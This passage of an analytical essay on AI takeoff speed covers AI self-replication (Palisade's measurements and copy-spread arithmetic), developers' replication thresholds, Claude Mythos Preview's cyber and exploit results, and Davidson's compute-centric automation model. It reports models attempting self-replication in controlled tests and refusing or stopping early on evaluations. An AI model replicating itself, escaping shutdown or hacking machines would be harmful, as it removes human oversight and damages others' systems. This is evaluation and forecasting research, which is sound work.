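The table uses a fixed list of skills, but a system may have several routes to the same end. One that can take payments in cryptocurrency, or break into computers instead of renting them, doesn't need a bank account, so a bank's identity check doesn't stop it. A model doesn't have to steal its weights if its developer has published them, so a company's decision to release a model removes that step overnight, without any model becoming more capable.

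People can also supply a missing part. If a person took over keeping the copies running, the system's chance would rise from 0.4% to 21% in the third year of the table and from 15% to 83% in the fourth. This would not be autonomous replication by the definition above, but it could do much of the same damage. Palisade's researchers treat people deliberately releasing such agents as a separate danger, and think that even people with few resources may soon be able to do it.

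Repeated attempts make the threshold even less sharp. A system with a 0.4% chance per try has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Real attempts are less independent, because the same obstacle tends to stop all of them and each failure may alert the people defending the machines.

So replication will probably come gradually, first with human help and against badly protected machines, and later without help and against better defences. Each combination of human help and defence has its own capability threshold. If these thresholds are spread out, like the midpoints of the hundred tasks in the first section, the overall danger rises fairly steadily even if each threshold is sharp.

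The spread of copies is less gradual, because it has a threshold like that of the nuclear pile. Suppose each copy makes $n$ attempts to install another before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. Each copy then produces on average

$$R = np$$

new ones. With 20 attempts, raising $p$ from 4% to 6% raises $R$ from 0.8 to 1.2. At 0.8, one system leads to about five copies in all, counting itself, before the chain dies out. At 1.2, each generation is a fifth larger than the last, and the tenth is about six times the size of the original group. Defenders affect $R$ as well, since it falls if they find copies sooner or secure more machines.

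The Decoder describes Palisade's simulation of replication far above that threshold. With the success rates Palisade measured and an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines, one simulated agent running Claude Opus produced 13,000 replicas in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit. The simulation leaves out defences and the shortage of suitable computers, which would lower $R$.

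### Where developers drew the line

AI developers' safety frameworks set out the precautions a company will take once its models reach a given ability. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that past versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed replication as an ability that required safeguards. The two companies defined it differently. OpenAI's 2023 framework considered the ability as a whole, and its highest level of risk from autonomy included a model that could survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal human direction. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as showing early signs of replication once it reached a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of component tasks.

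In the invented table, a rule like Anthropic's would trigger midway between the second and third years, about two years before the chance of doing everything reaches 50%. Because the average reaches 50% first, it is a poor guide to when a model can do everything but can be a useful early warning. The two-year gap assumes that success at each skill is independent of the others. If one shared ability, such as programming, decided all of them, a model that managed one part would usually manage the rest, and the chance of doing everything would reach 50% at about the same time as the average. Palisade found that its success rates rose closely in line with gains in hacking and coding, which suggests that at least some of the skills improve together.

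A critic objected that Anthropic's wording defined the ability by the test result. A model could then officially lack the ability because testers had failed to bring it out. This might happen when a model refuses tasks or stops early, as some did on RepliBench.

Both companies later moved away from replication as a trigger. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold with a checkpoint based on software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt further tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework moved replication to a list of research topics. Both companies kept thresholds for AI that can do AI research.

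Without a trigger, companies can use component tests to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a necessary skill. That argument gets weaker as the last weak skills improve, and it fails if the list of tested skills omits a route that a system could take. The tests also don't measure whether a model would try to replicate. The AI Security Institute had seen no model attempt to replicate spontaneously by the end of 2025, although scores on its tests had risen twelvefold. Palisade's paper reports that models have made such attempts in other controlled tests, usually after the testers set up a situation that prompted them.

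## Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026

Palisade's replication results rose with the models' hacking skill. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. It gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described "a striking leap" in scores since Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Within weeks some analysts had calculated that the model was half a year ahead of schedule, and others that it was roughly on time. They used different measures, and some had results from an earlier version of the model.

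### The general index

Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for the system card. It kept the statistical method but used hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted two joined lines to the scores of its own record-setting models. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on which model marked the join.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind those ratios. If the two trend lines meet at Claude Opus 4.5, progress rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If they meet at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but the second line then covers only the two months before Mythos Preview. A slope over such a short period depends heavily on the release date. An eight-point gain is 48 points a year if it takes two months and 24 if it takes four. The ratio therefore doesn't show whether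 capability jumped once or began growing faster.

The gain itself is easier to interpret. Reading Anthropic's chart by eye, Forecasting AI Futures put Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. By the measure of a jump in the first section, that is

$$J = \frac{161 - 153}{15.7} - 0.17 \approx 0.34 \text{ years},$$

or about four months. Anthropic warned that the model's error bars were large because few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well, and that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the score.

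Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about language models, thought people were overreacting. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, urged readers alarmed by METR's chart to take a deep breath. In a post on X, Marcus cited the writer Ramez Naam for the claim that Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch AI's index, which covers a broader range of skills. But that was not Epoch AI's own figure. Naam had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, and Epoch AI had not yet published a general score for the model, according to Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

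A more careful estimate supports Marcus on this point. *How good is Mythos?*, a May blog post by Point Estimate, ran the model's published benchmark results through Epoch AI's public code and got a score of 160.4, or 161.5 with a set of benchmarks the blogger considered better. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models reaches about 159 by 7 April 2026. The model was therefore one to two months ahead of trend, with a range from one month behind to four and a half months ahead.

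Mythos Preview scores about 161 on both Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scores 155.2 on Epoch AI's and about 152.5 on Anthropic's. The eight-point jump on Anthropic's index is therefore a third smaller on Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that pattern in most generations of Claude, though the gap in maths may be closing.

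The date assigned to Mythos Preview is also open to dispute. Point Estimate dated other models by their general release but had to date this one by its announcement. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and that gap is about as long as the model's whole lead on the general index.

Individual benchmarks varied widely. These are Point Estimate's figures:

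| Benchmark | Mythos Preview's score | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing bugs in public software | 93.9% | 10 |
| SWE-bench Pro, a separate set of programming problems | 77.8% | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions, without web search | 56.8% | 1.2 |
| CyberGym, reproducing known security flaws | 83.1% | about 0 |

The ten-month figure is mostly an illusion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had barely moved for almost a year, so the earlier rate $r$ was close to zero, and dividing a modest gain by it gives many months. The gain itself is also suspect. OpenAI had found that at least 16.4% of the problems were invalid, so a model that had never seen the answers should score no more than about 84%. Mythos Preview scored high enough that it must have solved more than half of the invalid problems. Anthropic argues that memorised answers are not the main reason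 for the improvement, but Point Estimate doubts this.

### METR's reading

METR tested an early version of the model in March and estimated its 50% time horizon to be at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

That interval is too wide to settle the argument. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so the early version of Mythos Preview could have been anywhere from slightly worse than Opus 4.6 to 2.2 doublings better, which is more than six months of progress at the 89-day doubling time. The trend alone would have lengthened 12 hours to about 19 by April, so a horizon of 16 hours would be unremarkable and one of 55 hours would be a large jump.

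Before METR published its result, two writers predicted it from the model's score on Anthropic's index. Todd expected about 40 hours, which is inside METR's interval, and Forecasting AI Futures expected 87, well outside it. Forecasting AI Futures assumed that all of Anthropic's 4.3-fold speed-up would carry over to METR's tasks. METR's result is evidence against that assumption, but it isn't decisive, because the final model was stronger than the one METR tested.

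Todd was more interested in the 80% horizon, and thought six hours would confirm an acceleration. The AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated that, for leading models since o1-preview, METR's 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4 months with it. This is only partial evidence, because one model can't change a fitted slope much, but a model six months ahead of schedule should have changed it more.

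### The cyber trends

AISI also measures time horizons for hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. In November 2025 it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, counting from the first reasoning models in late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a few weeks later, "substantially exceeded both doubling rate trends". AISI does not know whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

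The size of the break is unclear because AISI didn't have enough long tasks to measure it. Its longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Fitting a logistic curve requires some failures to show where the success rate starts to fall, so these results give a lower bound on the time horizon but no upper bound.

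AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the success rates are too high for AISI to calculate any horizon. Newer models benefit most from extra tokens, so the limit holds them back more, and AISI's method may understate the break. AISI also has few long tasks and has timed people on few of those, so the estimate could also be too high or too low.

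### Counting steps and counting completions

For its other measurement, which doesn't use time horizons, AISI built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. It estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

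AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps of the attack on average, or half of it, and Mythos Preview completed 22, or about two-thirds. The share of attempts that finished the whole attack rose from zero to 30%. Mythos Preview finished three times and was the first model to do so.

The earlier formula for tasks with many steps shows how both can be true. Suppose a model succeeds at each of the 32 steps with probability $q$, and the first failure ends the attempt. The average number of steps completed is then

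$$S = q + q^2 + \dots + q^{32},$$

and the chance of finishing is $q^{32}$. An average of 16 steps requires $q = 95.3\%$, which gives a 22% chance of finishing. An average of 22 steps requires $q = 97.6\%$, which gives 46%. Halving the failure rate per step adds six steps to the average and doubles the chance of finishing. The models finished less often than this, 0% and 30% of the time, which could be bad luck or a sign that some late steps were harder than the rest.

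The first completion was also less surprising than it sounded. Point Estimate points out that Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt. Ten attempts is also a small sample. If both models had the same true success rate, Mythos Preview would have gotten all three completions by chance about one time in ten. The average number of steps is a better measure of steady progress because it includes every attempt, even the failures, though a network's owner cares more about completions.

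AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had finished that network before. Six completions against none for Opus 4.6 would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. The improvement over the earlier version's three completions is less certain, because equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. GPT-5.5 matched the earlier version, finishing the first network in three of ten attempts.

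### Seven months ahead, or less than one

Epoch AI published its own estimate in June, but only for cyber skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

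A month earlier, Point Estimate had pooled the available cyber tests and found Mythos Preview only three weeks ahead, slightly less than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI offers two reasons why many early comparisons showed little difference between the models. Some testers had the early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, not the stronger one Glasswing partners received in April. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated. Point Estimate considered CyberGym the strongest evidence against a large jump, but Epoch AI suspects that models have essentially reached its ceiling, partly because its instructions are unclear. Newer, harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, separated the models.

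These newer tests mostly measure exploit development, or turning a known weakness into a working attack, and the change there was large. In an earlier trial with the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 turned known flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a test that Anthropic built from those flaws. Nearly all its successes relied on the same two bugs, but it still beat the older models after Anthropic removed those bugs.

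Finding vulnerabilities is a different skill, and the evidence for a jump there is weak. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities published was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending had jumped too, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners.

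An attacker has to both find a weakness and exploit it. Earlier models were already good at finding weaknesses but poor at exploiting them, so progress in exploitation made a large difference. As in the invented replication table, the whole task became possible only when models gained the missing skill.

### Where the extra ability came from

The most popular explanation is an unusually large training run. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times as large. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guesses that Anthropic trained it with around $10^{27}$ FLOP. That is twice the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI had released nine months earlier, but the fivefold trend would have more than tripled compute in that time. A run of that size would have been normal for the industry but may have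 been a big step for Anthropic, which would explain why the model stands out against earlier Claude models but much less against models from all companies. But Greenblatt's figure is speculation based on Anthropic's total supply of compute, and prices also depend on how scarce chips are.

Part of the gain was Anthropic catching up. On Epoch AI's line, the expected score when Opus 4.6 came out was about 157, and Opus 4.6 scored 1.7 points below that. Two months later, Mythos Preview scored between 1.1 and 2.3 points above the line. Anthropic therefore gained three or four points relative to the line, and about half of that made up the earlier shortfall.

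Targeted training is harder to assess, because Anthropic has not published what it did. AISI sees cyber skill increasingly as a by-product of better programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Marcus credits much of the recent progress to the tools around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that check the output. His explanation may be true of products, but it fits AISI's results badly. AISI uses a simple agent program and a fixed token limit to compare models, and Mythos Preview still did much better than Opus 4.6.

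The lead on the general index could be due to chance alone, since it is smaller than its margin of error. Chance is a poor explanation for the cyber results, because a second company's model also exceeded both of AISI's trends within weeks.

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models of the time had given no significant help. It showed some details to outside reviewers but has not published them, so the public cannot check this account. Anthropic also argues that any AI speed-up in building Mythos Preview came from the weaker models before it, which were probably not good enough to have caused the gains.

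Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the company's old trend. If Anthropic had found a way to improve all its models faster, Opus 4.7 should have benefited, unless the method came too late for it. Forecasting AI Futures concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, came out in June and was only modestly better at cyber tasks. On one test of complete attacks, it succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

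Todd had suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also ahead of Epoch AI's general trend. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra both stayed close to it, so the general index shows no kink in spring 2026. If there was a jump, it was small, and new releases were close to the trend again within months.

### A jump in one skill and a smooth average

An average over many skills can hide a jump in one of them. Suppose cyber tasks make up a tenth of a general index, and a new model is seven months ahead of trend on those tasks and on trend everywhere else. The index would put the model about three weeks ahead of trend, which is well within the index's margin of error. A model three weeks ahead on every task would get the same score.

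The claim that capability grows as smoothly as its inputs therefore holds up fairly well for Mythos Preview's average capability, but less well for its exploit development. Even there the break was moderate, since compute growing fivefold a year grows only about 2.6-fold in seven months. A rival also came close within weeks, as Christiano would expect in a crowded field.

The jump in one skill, writing exploits, led Anthropic to withhold a finished model from general sale and set up a programme to repair other people's software before similar models spread. In February, someone extending Epoch AI's trend line to April would have predicted a general score of about 159 and been wrong by a point or two. But they could not have told from that line that the next model would routinely write exploits that Opus 4.6 had managed only twice in several hundred attempts.

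## Tom Davidson's model of task automation

Claude Mythos Preview became much more useful to an attacker when it gained one missing skill, although its average ability stayed close to trend. Economic models of automation apply the same idea to all the work people do. The best known comes from Davidson's (2023) *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In his model, AI ability rises smoothly with compute, and the result is still the three-year takeoff mentioned in the first section.

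### Why the last tasks matter most

Imagine an economy that needs many tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels for every engine. Extra work on one task is worthless unless the others keep up. Suppose AI takes over a share $a$ of the tasks and does as much of each as the economy needs. If the workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets $1/(1-a)$ times as many people as before, and output rises by the same factor:

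$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = \frac{1}{1-a}.$$

| Share of tasks automated | Output, compared with no automation | Gain from automating one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1% |
| 50% | 2 times | 2% |
| 90% | 10 times | 11% |
| 99% | 100 times | no limit |

If the automated share of tasks rises by a steady ten percentage points a year, output growth accelerates from 11% in the first year to 25% in the sixth and 100% in the ninth. This would still be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because output triples in the four years before it first doubles in a single year.

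The result depends heavily on workers changing jobs. If nobody moves, each remaining task still has its original number of workers, so output does not rise until AI can do the last task, and then it jumps.

Davidson relaxes the fixed proportions, so that plentiful work on one task can partly make up for scarce work on another. A parameter, $\rho$, sets how far this goes. Very negative values mean nearly fixed proportions, and his best guess is −0.5. With unlimited AI on the automated tasks, the factor becomes

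$$\left(\frac{1}{1-a}\right)^{1-1/\rho} = \frac{1}{(1-a)^3}.$$

In Davidson's model, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8. The multiplier is 2 if AI produces only as much on each automated task as workers now produce on each remaining one, and 8 if AI labor is unlimited. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by about 1.25 to 2.

Davidson's full model also gives some tasks to machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. He guesses that unlimited AI doing all mental work, with no extra equipment, would raise world output only about sixfold but speed up computer chip research about a hundredfold, because he thinks research depends less on equipment.

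### From compute to tasks

The model's input is the effective compute of the largest training run:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{dollars spent}.$$

The three growth rates add up when measured in orders of magnitude a year. Software here means the quality of the training algorithms.

Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. He counts AI as able to "readily" automate a task if companies would profit from the switch and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized it. There must also be enough compute to run AI in place of everyone now doing the task. AI that met this standard for 20% of mental tasks could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output, because workers are paid about half of the current $100 trillion.

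His best guess is that training an AI to do every mental task would take $10^{36}$ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, and that 20% of tasks would take $10^{32}$. He calls the ratio between them the effective FLOP gap. It is four orders of magnitude, with a plausible range of one to eight. The model's code fills in the other shares from those two numbers:

| Share of mental tasks AI can do | Training compute needed with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) |
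|---|---|
| 5% | $4 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 20% | $10^{32}$ |
| 50% | $5 \times 10^{33}$ |
| 100% | $10^{36}$ |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 10 percentage points at the bottom of the table and 22 at the top. This is much more gradual than the steep rises in the first section. The fast takeoff comes mostly from automated work speeding up the growth of compute.

### The feedback that shortens twelve years to five

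Davidson began with a rough calculation that left out any help from AI. Effective compute in the largest training run would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, then slow to about 0.4 once developers could no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips they used in one run. At an average of 0.5, crossing four orders of magnitude takes eight years. When he modeled human investment more carefully, this lengthened to about twelve years.

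He then let AI contribute in three ways. Automation raises world output, which provides more money for training. It speeds up chip research, which makes compute cheaper. It also speeds up software research, which gets more out of the same compute. He also assumed investors would "wake up" once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. After that, spending on chip research would grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and spending on software research by 25% instead of 20%. With these additions, the takeoff took about five years.

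A short calculation shows where a reduction of this size can come from. Suppose human researchers alone would raise the automated share at a constant rate $v$, and AI takes over research tasks at the same pace as other tasks. By the formula above, research then goes $1/(1-a)$ times as fast:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{v}{1-a}.$$

Going from 20% to 100% takes $0.8/v$ without AI's help and

$$\int_{0.2}^{1} \frac{1-a}{v}\,da = \frac{0.32}{v}$$

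with it, which is 2.5 times faster. Davidson's simulations also gave a factor of about 2.5. The close match is partly luck, since his model includes stronger gains from automation and diminishing returns to research, which pull in opposite directions.

The model has no sudden step, but growth speeds up sharply near the end. These are the median doubling times, in years, from Davidson's simulations:

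| Quantity | 10 years before full automation | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Software | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Davidson thinks the growth of world output here is too fast, because the model ignores the time companies take to put AI to use.

The headline figure of about three years is the median of 10,000 simulations, each with parameters drawn at random from Davidson's ranges. He redrew any set that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work lowered the median takeoff to three. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years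 in another tenth. To account for what the model leaves out, Davidson gives a wider range, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20.

### Assumptions that shorten or lengthen the takeoff

The time is roughly the size of the gap divided by the speed of crossing it. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give three combinations:

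| Case | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Speed (orders of magnitude a year) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 0.5 years |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

When Davidson varied one parameter at a time, the compute needed for full automation had the largest effect on takeoff length. Lowering the median requirement from $10^{36}$ FLOP to about $10^{31}$ shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap between the compute needed for partial automation and for full automation. The largest training run would also still use a small share of the world's chips, so a developer could scale it up quickly by taking chips from other uses.

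A wider gap lengthens the takeoff but can bring full automation forward. If the requirement for doing every task stays at $10^{36}$ FLOP, a wider gap means that AI can do the first 20% of tasks with less compute. AI therefore starts helping with research earlier, which brings full automation closer.

Several other parameters describe obstacles to research. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work. Ideas also get harder to find, and tasks that AI can't yet do slow the rest. In Davidson's best guess, each doubling of all past research spending produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If these obstacles are larger than he assumes, the feedback weakens and the takeoff lengthens back towards twelve years.

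Developers can also let a model think for longer instead of training a larger one. Davidson thought this could lower the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, because by then the world would have vast amounts of compute for running AI. Including this effect moved his best-guess forecast for full automation about five years earlier. Developers later made this trade on a large scale with the reasoning models of 2024.

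### Doubts about the gap

No one has measured the gap, and Davidson's different kinds of evidence give different estimates of it. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which suggests a gap of five orders of magnitude. Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points. Extrapolating that to a brain ten times as large gives 120 more points, which suggests a gap of only about two orders of magnitude.

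He also argues that it is hard to automate a fifth of a job, because its parts depend on one another and companies have to reorganise the work around the AI. An AI good enough to be worth that trouble may be nearly good enough to do the whole job, which would narrow the gap. The gap would be wider if the hardest tasks need a much more expensive kind of training, in which a model works on each example for months instead of seconds.

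*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a referee's comments on Davidson's draft, objects to much of this evidence. The distance between a beginner and a champion at Go is a poor guide, because only the best players earn a living from the game. Looking at progress within a single field also misses the large differences between fields, since AI had already passed people at some tasks when it had barely started on others. The referee thinks comparisons across tasks are the relevant ones, and that they set a minimum for the gap. If the gap has to be at least four orders of magnitude and also at least two, averaging the two minimums makes no sense. If language tasks alone span four orders of magnitude and tasks learned by trial and error add another four, the total could be over eight.

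Davidson agrees in his published report that economic tasks vary more than the language tests do, but he kept four as his best guess because the other evidence pointed lower. The referee's argument seems stronger on this point. Brain size may be evidence about general intelligence, but machines have very different strengths and weaknesses from people, and the model concerns the last task that AI can't do.

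The model also fills in the other shares arbitrarily. Suppose a user raises the compute needed for the hardest tasks from $10^{36}$ to $10^{39}$ FLOP but still assumes that 20% of tasks need $10^{32}$. The code then lowers the compute needed for the first 5% by a factor of about twelve, so investment accelerates earlier. There is no obvious reason why harder final tasks should make the first ones easier.

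The referee expected a faster takeoff than Davidson did, for two reasons. First, better algorithms may help more as compute grows, as the Transformer did. By the referee's figures, simply multiplying the gains from compute and algorithms could understate the benefit of one such design change by a factor of about 150 between $10^{24}$ and $10^{36}$ FLOP. Second, a new trick, comparable to getting models to write out their reasoning, might take AI quickly to full automation. Reasoning models used a trick of this kind, but it produced a jump worth about a year of progress, well short of full automation. Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a jump worth more than ten years of progress near human level.

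Kannegieter, who also reviewed the report, gave five reasons to expect full automation later. Data is one of the model's main omissions. Davidson agrees that data could slow the takeoff if good data takes a long time to produce, or speed it up if developers can produce it quickly.

### Investment and workers in GATE

Davidson assumed that investment grows at one rate before investors recognize AI's economic potential and at another afterwards, rather than deriving it from profit. He described these as "hacky assumptions". The model therefore would not show a case in which an AI company creates a great deal of value but keeps too little of it to pay for the next training run.

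*GATE*, Epoch AI's model from the first section, replaces the assumed growth rates with the choices of an imaginary planner, who divides the world's output each year between consumption, AI chips, research on chips and software, and ordinary equipment to give people the most valuable consumption over time. The planner spends more on AI when the expected gain in later consumption justifies it. Expanding the stock of chips quickly raises costs, so the planner spreads investment out. In an optional version, the planner doesn't know how much compute automation needs and learns about it from events, which probably lowers investment at first.

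This explains better why spending grows, but *GATE* models a benevolent planner rather than a company. It has no competition between laboratories, no market power and no prices, so it can't show whether a company would run out of money or release a model early to beat a rival.

In Davidson's basic version, AI can do a task only if it has enough training compute. In *GATE*, a model that is somewhat too small for a task can still do it by using more compute each time it performs the task, up to a limit. If the two kinds of compute traded off one for one, a task that needed ten times the compute of the largest training run would cost ten times as much to perform. Tasks therefore start out expensive for AI to perform and then get cheaper, as Christiano's argument assumes.

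Davidson assumed that people move to other tasks as soon as AI takes over theirs. He thinks this assumption matters little if AI takes over parts of jobs, since the same person carries on with the rest, but matters more if AI replaces whole occupations. *GATE* can model either extreme, with workers moving freely or not at all. With $\rho = -0.5$ and unlimited AI, the total supply of labor rises by a factor of $1/(1-a)^3$ if workers move and $1/(1-a)^2$ if they do not. At 50% automation ($a = 0.5$), those factors are 8 and 4. Real economies lie somewhere between, and *GATE* cites research on trade and other large shocks that finds workers move slowly.

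The effect on output is smaller, because output also needs equipment and land. If labor had a weight of 0.6 in production, a tenfold increase in labor would raise output only about fourfold ($10^{0.6}$) until people built more equipment.

*GATE* probably understates growth in other ways. It leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI, because including it can make growth so explosive that the planner's problem has no solution. In a review of the model, Ryan Greenblatt objects that it ignores the possibility that AI will become much better or faster than people at research, or find quicker ways to build chip factories. Greenblatt considers these the most important questions about takeoff.

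Bottlenecks also affect what people pay for automated work. When tasks complement one another, a task that becomes plentiful becomes cheap, and spending shifts to the scarce ones, which economists call the Baumol effect. With $\rho = -0.5$, if AI supplies 100 times as much of one task as people supply of another, buyers spend a tenth as much on the AI's task as on the people's ($100^{-0.5}$). Revenue from AI can therefore lag far behind the amount of work AI does.

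### Revenue, use and releases in 2026

Investment has grown faster than Davidson assumed. In his model, world spending on AI compute doubles about every three years once investors recognize AI's economic potential, which happens when AI can do 6% of tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have nearly tripled their capital spending in two years.

Software has probably also improved faster than Davidson assumed. His starting rate was a doubling every 2.5 years, slower than even the low end of the range in the first section. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in 4 years at that low end and in 2.4 years at the best guess, without any help from AI. Davidson's rough calculation gave eight years. The best models have often used less compute than the fivefold trend, so these times may be too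 short, but they make his original assumptions about inputs look cautious.

Revenue has also grown quickly, from a small base. In August 2026 The Business Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, and Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July. Davidson estimated that automating 1% of mental tasks would mean AI adding about $500 billion a year to world output. By that measure, the two companies' combined revenue corresponds to automating about 0.2% of mental tasks. The value of the work is probably higher than the revenue, since customers pay less than a service is worth to them and the Baumol effect holds prices down. Even if the value were five times the revenue, AI would have automated only about 1% of tasks. By the simple formula, that would raise output by 1%, an increase hard to distinguish from ordinary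 growth.

AI use is spreading more slowly than AI revenue is growing. The share of US companies that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Revenue can grow much faster than the number of users if existing customers use AI more heavily, as programmers have done.

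Programming is also where researchers can best see how much of the extra work reaches a finished product. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

The bottleneck formula can reproduce this difference. Suppose a release needs coding and other work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it functions, and programmers spend the time they save on that other work. If coding took a share $c$ of the time and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by 30% when

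$$\frac{1}{1 - c + c/2.8} = 1.3,$$

which gives $c \approx 0.36$. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. Any further gain would have to come from automating that work as well.

This is only an illustration, because 180% is the largest effect the study found and more code is not the same as faster coding, as some of the extra code may have been of little use. If the explanation is roughly right, large gains in AI's ability to code will have a modest effect on finished software until AI can also test, review and plan, and the effect will then grow quickly. The missing downloads suggest another limit, because people have only so much time to try new programs. Davidson expects shorter delays in AI research, where companies can use their own systems without waiting for customers or regulators.

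## AI research at Anthropic since October 2025

Anthropic uses its Claude models to write code and run experiments for their successors, so better models can speed up the development of the next ones. In 2026 the company let METR examine its internal records to find out how much this speeds up progress. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because good ideas get harder to find and much AI progress depends on growth in compute. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this conclusion to "well-specified tasks", whose results are easy to grade.

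### What METR could see and what it could publish

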